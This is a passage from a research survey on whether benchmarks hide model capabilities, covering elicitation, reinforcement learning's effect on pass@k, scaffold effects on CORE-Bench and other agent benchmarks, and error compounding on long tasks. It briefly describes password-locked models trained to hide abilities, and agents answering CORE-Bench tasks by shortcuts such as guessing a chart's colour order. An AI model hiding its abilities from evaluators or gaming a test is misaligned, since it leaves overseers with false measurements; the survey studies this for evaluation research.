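Suppose training on 1,000 examples lowers the loss from 2.2 to 0.2, and we add up how far the loss is above 0.2 on each example. If the loss drops to 0.2 after only ten examples, the total is about 10 × 2 = 20. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the average excess is 1 and the total is about 1,000. In the first case the model needed little more than an indication of the task, while in the second it took in information throughout training. A fast drop does not prove that the model already had the skill, however, because a single example can sometimes remove most of the uncertainty about an unfamiliar rule.

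Researchers can also deliberately hide an ability and test which methods recover it. *The Elicitation Game* did this with models trained to perform well only when given a password. Prompting without the password recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the models where it was better hidden. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not program. Because the abilities were hidden artificially, however, the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training leaves abilities hard to elicit.

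#### Equal preparation for old and new models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) comes closest to running the two-by-two test across model generations. The researchers divided 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

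The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this fine-tuning, so the newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The result of the two-by-two test is therefore negative, as it would be if the fine-tuning gave the older models something the newer ones already had.

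This is probably because developers had begun to include such preparation in pretraining. Some added question-and-answer data to the pretraining text, and others chose text that raised benchmark scores. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reformatted the MMLU questions so that models no longer had to choose among listed options, the newer models' lead disappeared without any fine-tuning. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

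Ruthenis, arguing for a plateau, took the fact that newer small models matched older large ones as a sign that better methods had improved models by a whole tier. In this study, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, but the two used similar amounts of pretraining compute because the smaller one was trained on much more text. Much of the progress that Ruthenis credited to better methods may have been ordinary scaling that the parameter count doesn't show, plus training on the kinds of task in the test.

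Giving every model the same fine-tuning shrank the differences between generations and revealed differences due to scale. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than chance on both benchmarks, so making Pythia larger seemed to bring no benefit. Afterwards, its scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores generally began to rise above chance at about 10^22 FLOPs of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about a twentieth of that compute. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports the same kind of shift on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where full fine-tuning put even the smallest model in the study past the point at which scores begin to rise.

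The MMLU result is a good example of a gain from scale that the old method hid, because questions from other tests are unlikely to have taught the models the facts needed for MMLU. The GSM8K result is less clear, because 600,000 mathematics examples could have taught the models a lot of mathematics.

### Does reinforcement learning reveal abilities or create them?

The same doubt applies more strongly to reasoning models, whose gains come largely from reinforcement learning. Interconnects argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already in the base model. It says that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now raises mathematics scores more than training on millions of worked solutions used to, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

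Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this view with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail at pass@1, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If a base model can already solve a problem given many attempts, training it to succeed on the first attempt makes an existing ability reliable.

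They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, on mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt (pass@1), in some cases by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

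The lines can cross when training makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and training raises this rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50% because the trained model never solves the other problem.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those the model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it used sound reasoning at least once. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) did extend what a model could solve. They concluded that the RLVR methods of the time stayed within the base model's abilities,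 but left open whether larger training runs or longer interaction with an environment would go further.

Newer evidence supports part of this conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In another experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the grading ignored formatting. The paper calls this a modest gain in reasoning, but accuracy alone can't show whether the base model would have found the same answers with more attempts.

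#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some papers object to the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects to using a single total. It tracks individual problems through training and finds that a fair number go from unsolved to solved within 256 attempts, but even more go from solved to unsolved. The total therefore falls even though the model has gained some abilities.

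Other researchers have tested models on problems that require new strategies or new combinations of skills, with mixed results. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial problems designed to require strategies the base model lacked, and training in stages brought the model to a perfect score on one family of them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models then handled longer lists of numbers, and forms of expression that had not appeared in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models learned separate mathematical skills well but often failed to combine them, and their scores stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

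*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features (patterns of activity inside the model) that were linked to reasoning, absent early in training and present at the end. The paper presents them as evidence that RLVR builds new abilities, but the base model may have been able to produce the same answers in another way.

The most useful reply explains why ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the base model's reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from GRPO, the most common algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each worth 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training reinforces or discourages an attempt according to its advantage:

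advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

Cai and colleagues therefore trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts, then returned to reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add abilities, and it shows that very little teaching may be enough.

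The zero-advantage problem also gives a reason to expect scaling and post-training to complement each other. Suppose that a larger pretraining run raises a model's success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 5%. A small benchmark could easily miss that five-point gain. With groups of eight attempts, however, the old model would produce at least one success in only 0.8% of groups, and the new one in 34%. The new model would get a useful training signal about 40 times as often, so the same training recipe could succeed with it after failing with its predecessor. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, takes a compatible view of the whole dispute, calling it unresolved and suggesting that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

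#### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the training method settles nothing. Post-training of either kind starts from the probabilities that the base model gives to possible responses, and shifts them. For reinforcement learning that also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, the best achievable result has a simple form, borrowed from the physics of free energy:

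new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10, or about 22,000. How much this raises a benchmark score depends on how often the base model was already right. If it was right once in a thousand attempts, it will be right about 96% of the time after training. If it was right once in a billion, it will be right about once in 45,000, which is too rare to change the score.

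Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its accessible support. Training that makes those behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. They distinguish four cases:

- The model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training makes it consistent.
- The right behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts, and training makes it common. Benchmark scores can jump, which makes this case easy to mistake for creation.
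- Success depends on a series of steps that are each unlikely, so repeated attempts rarely get to the end. Here training needs help from search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- The behaviour is out of reach altogether until someone supplies new information or a better base model.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition with no budget, under which an ability is new only if the base model could never show it in any number of attempts. But language models generally give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so almost nothing would count as new under that definition. Setting a budget makes the distinction usable, but whether a skill counts as new then depends on the budget. For example, a skill that appears once in 1,000 attempts would count as new if the evaluator stops at 100 attempts, but not if they continue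 to 10,000.

Li and Liu propose a way to classify gains but do not test how common each case is. By their standard, the studies that compare pass@k suggest that much of the early improvement from RLVR in mathematics was elicitation. Gains on tasks with many dependent steps are harder to classify, because when a model fails all of a few hundred attempts, the failures do not show which steps it could already do.

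### When "hidden" is the wrong word

The two-by-two test cannot distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one. A new method may help the new model more because it brings out a capability the model already had from pretraining, or because the new model learns more from the same training. In both cases, the model and the method are complements, and little of the new model's advantage appears with the old method.

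Only the first case involves a hidden ability. PaLM's largest model could solve many GSM8K problems before anyone changed the prompt, so its answer-only score of 17.9% understated what it could do. If a model learns a strategy from a teacher's solutions, its earlier score was correct, because it could not yet solve the problems. The score did not show that the model was ready to learn, which is a benefit of scaling but not a hidden skill. Interconnects similarly claims that larger base models can absorb far more varied changes in post-training than smaller ones.

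This difference matters for models that people already use. Donoway and colleagues note that someone with few resources may need only a little data or computation to bring out an ability that a model already has. An ability that the model still has to learn takes more information, which the person who wants it must supply.

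## How scaffolds built for older models hold back newer ones

Changing the scaffold does not change a model's parameters, so if the score rises, the model has not learned anything new. This evidence therefore avoids the question of whether training reveals an ability or creates one. However, it is still hard to interpret because the scaffold may do part of the task itself.

### One task, step by step

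*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures that run in a loop around the model. In simplified form:

context = C(state)

action ~ model(context)

observation, new state = U(state, action)

The loop repeats until a third procedure, T, ends the run. The state includes the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. C selects what the model sees, and U carries out the model's actions. Only the second line involves the model. The rest is ordinary software, which developers often wrote to compensate for the weaknesses of the models they had.

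The tasks in CORE-Bench Hard illustrate the loop well. The agent receives the code, data and README file of a published paper, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the agent had to find the accuracy measure reported by a classification program. The links to the data folder were broken, and the program crashed when it started 16 parallel workers. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the links, set the number of workers to zero and got the answer.

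A scaffold's instructions can slow a stronger model. A weak model that misses steps benefits from a detailed procedure, such as installing every package, running the main script and opening the figure. A stronger model may lose time following it when a single short script would do. To-do lists carry a similar risk. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, which instructs the model in its prompts to keep to-do lists. In one run the model made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

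A tool for viewing images helps a model that cannot find a number in the program's text output, but a model that could compute the number exactly may read it off a chart instead. With CORE-Agent, CORE-Bench's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 read answers off images in 56% of runs, compared with 1% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. When agents fell back on an image after abandoning the paper's code or giving up, they were right only about half the time. Tools can also be too hard for a weak model to use. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, which uses more complex tool calls.

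As a run gets longer, the scaffold has to manage the model's history. Terminus-2, another scaffold in that study, has the model summarise its history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain. Without this, a model with a short context would have to stop. A model that works for longer accumulates more findings that a summary may omit, such as a broken link it found an hour earlier. A scaffold that still compresses at an older model's context limit would also discard material that a newer model could have kept.

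Finally, the scaffold controls when failed steps are retried and when the run ends. Suppose an old model can solve 20 of 45 tasks and never needs more than 40 turns to solve one. A 40-turn limit doesn't lower its score, and it saves money on the 25 tasks the model would fail anyway. A new model can solve 35, but the extra 15 take about 70 turns each. Under the old limit, both models score 44%. With a limit of 100 turns, the old model still scores 44% and the new one scores 78%.

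### The CORE-Bench Hard case

In late 2025 something close to this invented example happened on the real benchmark. The team behind CORE-Bench also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, which tests many models with the same scaffolds so that people can compare them. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1, a model three months older. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the benchmark with Claude Code and sent the team his results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's post of December 2025, gives scores for four models:

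| Model (2025 release) | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change, in tasks out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May) | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 (August) | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Opus 4.5 (November) | 42% | 78% | +16 |

The newest model is far ahead in the Claude Code column, but anyone who read only the CORE-Agent column would have concluded that progress stopped in August.

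In the two-by-two test of the two Opus models, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. The interaction is 36 − (−9) = 45 points, or 20 tasks. Claude Code multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of success by 4.8 and Opus 4.1's by 0.7, so the interaction does not come from the shape of the scoring curve. By the leaderboard's estimate, which ignores discounts for repeated text, Opus 4.5's run cost $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent, so more computation does not explain its higher score either.

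These figures are rough because there are only 45 tasks. If we treat the four runs as independent, the 95% margin on the interaction is about 28 points either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 17 to 72. The apparent decline from 51% to 42% could easily be due to chance, so the old column is better read as showing no visible progress than as getting worse. Each score also comes from a single run, and the 51% may have been lucky. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official leaderboard, lists three other runs of Opus 4.1 without Claude Code that scored between 33% and 42%, though some used other settings. If Opus 4.1 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the interaction would still have been 36 points.

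#### From 78% to 95%

Carlini also found that the benchmark was marking correct answers wrong. Its makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is 3, t is about 4.3, and s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs gave 0.809, 0.812 and 0.815, the grader would accept anything from about 0.797 to 0.827. But if all three gave exactly 0.812, s would be zero and the grader would accept only that value. It would reject an answer that differed in the twelfth decimal place, as can happen on another computer. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer.

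The team checked the answers from Opus 4.5 by hand and marked eight of the affected tasks correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. That left two failures in 44 tasks, or 95%. (The net gain was seven tasks, so one of the nine changes must have concerned a task that already counted as a pass.)

When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and most failures came well before the final answer, so there was little reason to look for faults in the grading. CORE-Bench had both of the problems that can hide a gain. CORE-Agent kept Opus 4.5's score down, and once Claude Code raised it, the faulty grading kept it from rising far above 78%. The 95% score does not belong in the two-by-two table because the team regraded only that one combination of model and scaffold.

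#### The two explanations

The CORE-Bench team was unsure why the scaffold made so much difference to Opus 4.5, but offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's low-level instructions, which had helped less capable models, may have hindered a more capable one.

The other two models don't fit the first hypothesis very well. If tuning of the 4.5 series fully explained the gains, Sonnet 4.5 should have gained far more from Claude Code than Sonnet 4 did, but it gained eight tasks and Sonnet 4 gained six. The second hypothesis predicts larger gains for stronger models. If we rank the four models by their Claude Code scores, the changes rise with rank, from −4 to +6, +8 and +16. But this is partly circular, because a lucky run with Claude Code would raise both a model's rank and its apparent gain.

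If the hypothesis about instructions is right, CORE-Agent obscured an ability that Opus 4.5 could have shown in a better scaffold from any developer. If the hypothesis about tuning is right, part of the gain came from post-training that helps mainly inside Anthropic's own software. Either way, the scores can't show how much pretraining contributed, because Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are successive models that may differ in pretraining, post-training or both.

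### What the corrected benchmark changed

Nadgir, Kapoor and other members of the team then checked the whole benchmark by reading the agents' logs. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. In one of these, an agent used the plotting library's default colour order to guess which line on a chart was blue. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

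They then ran three models in three scaffolds each. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold, and the last column is the one made by the model's own developer:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's 36-point advantage fell to less than 8 points, or three tasks, which is well within chance. The tasks and the grading changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Nadgir and colleagues did not rerun Opus 4.1, so the 45-point interaction rests only on the flawed version of the benchmark.

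The result for Opus 4.6 fits poorly with the hypothesis about instructions. If CORE-Agent held back more capable models, it should have held back Opus 4.6 at least as much as Opus 4.5. Instead, Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent and did slightly worse in Claude Code. Time limits may explain the lower score in Claude Code, where agents had 45 minutes per task, compared with five hours in CORE-Agent. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts. In the classification task described earlier, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer in Claude Code but ran out of time before submitting it.

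Scaffolds can still hold back recent models such as GPT-5.4. With CORE-Agent, it failed 19 tasks. With Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting, it passed 17 of those, along with every task it had passed with CORE-Agent. In one failure, CORE-Agent ended the run after eight messages because of the format of the model's output, before the analysis had started. GPT-5.4 also exchanged about as many messages on tasks it failed (36.0 on average) as on tasks it passed (36.8). Hard tasks should take longer, so this suggests that the scaffold was cutting its work short. A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would have put GPT-5.4 almost 50 points behind Opus 4.6, but the two models are within three points of each other when each uses its own developer's scaffold.

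In the logs, the scaffold also affected how agents responded when the paper's code broke. Agents fixed the original code in 82% of cases with Codex CLI and 49% with CORE-Agent. Those that found the cause and fixed it got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The rates were nearly the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so the difference is not simply due to harder tasks leading to rewrites. However, a language model did much of the work of sorting these attempts, and some may be mislabeled.

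A newer scaffold can also hold back an older model. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with the later version 0.130. With the later version, it ran two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Several groups have measured how much scaffolds matter elsewhere. Epoch AI compared scaffolds on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, of MIT's FutureTech group, analysed the data on HAL. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates the effects of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. METR's February 2026 comparison of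 its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex found much smaller effects, as did Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also presented at ICML 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Several scaffolds, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, usually a general and a specialised scaffold per benchmark | Explains more of the variation in scores at a given cost than the model does |
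| *How good is your harness?* | Models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model |
| Starace | 5 models × 3 scaffolds, 139 GAIA questions | 3 to 28 points within one model |
| METR | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two scaffolds each, time horizon | No significant difference |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models × 3 scaffolds, 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro | 0 to 8 points |

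**SWE-bench Verified.** In February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and reran the key models. Scores rose "significantly", according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed. A chart combining the old and new scores would have shown a jump in ability that no new model had caused. By default, Epoch AI now displays only the new results.

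Epoch AI also thinks that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, which is the opposite of what the overhang would imply. Saturation may partly explain this. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Faulty tests that reject correct repairs would lower the scores of the strongest combinations of model and scaffold most, so the benchmark is poorly suited to determining which models benefit more from scaffolds.

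Gundlach and colleagues analysed scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using log-odds to allow for the shape of the scoring curve. The benchmark and the cost of the run together accounted for about half of the variation. Adding the scaffold to the prediction improved it more than adding the model did. On one science benchmark, a specialised scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching scaffolds improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

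This analysis depends heavily on the baseline. Most of the comparisons are with a single general-purpose scaffold that requires the model to write Python code for every action. A worse baseline would have made all the other scaffolds look better. Developers may also have overfitted the specialised scaffolds to their benchmarks. The researchers suspect that scaffolds and training compute are complements, but acknowledge that their data cannot show this.

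**Terminal-Bench.** *How good is your harness?* also found that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested models on 89 tasks, with four attempts at each. In the DeepAgents scaffold, a DeepSeek model averaged 45.8% and MiniMax-M3 averaged 21.6%. In OpenCode, they averaged 40.4% and 39.6%. An evaluator would therefore have reported a 24-point lead for DeepSeek with DeepAgents, but nearly a tie with OpenCode.

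*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, concludes that agents with a better scaffold still need a model that is strong at planning, coding and debugging.

Before collecting data on GAIA, Starace wrote down a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The results contradicted it. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5, with no clear trend in either direction.

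The 28-point figure in the table is also for Opus 4.7. It excludes attempts that crashed because of a software fault, most of which were in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Two other ways of handling those attempts give about 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work.

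The gap between the best and worst scaffolds' scores exaggerates small effects, because it can never be negative and chance alone will produce a gap. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the expected gap would be about 7 points. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is therefore little evidence, on its own, that the choice of scaffold has any effect.

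### When the newer scaffold did not help

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. Many people suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because OpenAI and Anthropic had put so much work into their own, Codex and Claude Code.

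To check, METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements by repeated resampling. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favored the older scaffold, though not significantly. Earlier tests with other Claude and OpenAI models had not shown major improvements either.

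This is hard to reconcile with the idea that old scaffolds hold back new models. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, a 2024 model, and GPT-5 did at least as well in it as in OpenAI's own product. Opus 4.5 is also the model whose CORE-Bench score nearly doubled in Claude Code.

METR checked whether its tests had been unfair to the new scaffolds. It read the transcripts of tasks they had done badly on, and corrected some cases where the scoring had rejected right answers over a stray space or line break. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. The tests may still have been unfair, because METR's adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were, by its own account, rough, and it did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for coding. Both products are also designed to work with a person present, and the tests had no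 user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more if the user wished.

Vats and Golev ran two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds. Scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. For instance, OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out.

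### What could reconcile the two groups

The simplest explanation is that most pairings of model and scaffold work reasonably well and a few go badly wrong. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found both small and large gaps between scaffolds in a single experiment with seven scaffolds and 274 general tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart for nine models, but 39.2 points apart for a Qwen model. Results on CORE-Bench v1.1 are similar, with an 8-point spread for Opus 4.5 and a 44-point spread for GPT-5.4.

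If mismatches are rare, small studies will often miss them and large ones will usually find at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that one pairing in ten is a bad mismatch. A study with six pairings, like that of Vats and Golev, would include no mismatches 53% of the time. A study with 15 pairings would include at least one 79% of the time, and if it reported the largest gap it found, the mismatch would be its main result. METR tested four pairings, and its baselines were probably good, because it used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, the scaffolds in which its preliminary measurements suggested each model does better.

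This would also explain why two good scaffolds seldom differ much in score. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automated search to design a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2. Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with that scaffold and 74.7% with a strong hand-engineered one. Refining a scaffold that already works adds about two points, compared with the 40 points that fixing a serious fault can add.

Budgets also affect how much the choice of scaffold changes scores. When one scaffold needs many times more tokens than another, a tight limit will make their scores differ, while a generous limit will make only their costs differ. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks in Claude Code because of a 45-minute limit. METR allowed Opus 4.5 to use 8 million tokens, and quadrupling that limit changed little.

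The small studies could also have missed moderate effects. If two scaffolds disagree on a fifth of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores is about 12 points, so a real effect of 8 or 10 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance. METR thought it unlikely that a more closely matched model would have more than doubled GPT-5's time horizon in Codex, but a smaller improvement could still be large enough for many users to notice.

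These results suggest that how well a scaffold fits a model matters more than the scaffold's age. CORE-Agent worked well with Opus 4.6 but poorly with GPT-5.4, although both are newer than the models it was written for. An outdated scaffold can hide a model's improvement, as probably happened with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, but an evaluator can't assume this has happened without trying another scaffold.

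None of these studies compares models that differ only in pretraining compute. At best, they compare successive products or different sizes within one product line, which developers may post-train differently. The chain-of-thought experiments with PaLM avoided that problem. An equivalent test for scaffolds would give models pretrained at several scales the same post-training, then run each in both an old and a new scaffold.

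## Why long, real-world tasks show the gain late

Small differences in a model's accuracy matter more as a task gets longer. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. It then finishes n steps with probability p^n, and the length of task that it completes half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
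|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 98.1% | 36 | 15% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. The improvement from 95% to 98.1%, which was indistinguishable from chance variation on a 200-question benchmark, raises H from 14 steps to 36.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, an evaluator would need about 4,700 single-step questions and an answer key with almost no mistakes. About 64 tasks of 100 steps each would give the same chance. Those tasks contain 6,400 steps, so the model does no less work, but the evaluator only has to write and grade 64 tasks.

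*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to explain why progress can seem to be dying out when it isn't. If H doubles with each generation of models, from 1 step to 64, then single-step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gains shrink from 21 points to one while task length keeps doubling. Shrinking gains on a short test therefore can't rule out that error rates keep halving as models scale, though this doesn't prove that they do.

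### A running total

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave in practice on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

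On the first turn, all but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect, so a one-step test could hardly have separated them. Over more turns the larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones. Nobody had to train the models further or rewrite the prompt to see this, so it is a clean case of a benefit of scale that a saturated test hides and a longer test reveals. (With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law.)

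The models still fell well short of the formula's prediction. The best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a constant accuracy of 99% would have kept it above 50% until turn 69. Accuracy was falling as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history does some harm by itself, though very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were barely affected. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Scaling up did not help with this. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so it is likely to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

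Training models to reason before they answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 family. It also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed when it was given more than a handful of words at once and asked for the total straight away. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could handle over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. A longer test alone would not have shown that DeepSeek's model could be trained to work through 100 steps, because that took new post-training.

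The formula can also be too pessimistic for real work, where people and programs can often undo mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.5% and H rises from 69 to 138. If it repairs nine in ten, H is 693. A scaffold that checks the work after every change could therefore raise H as much as a tenfold cut in the model's error rate would. The running-total task had no such checks, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

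### What a short test leaves out

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes an expenses claim that shows what else long tasks require. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, fill in a form on an old-fashioned web portal, read the amounts off untidy receipts, match them with bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

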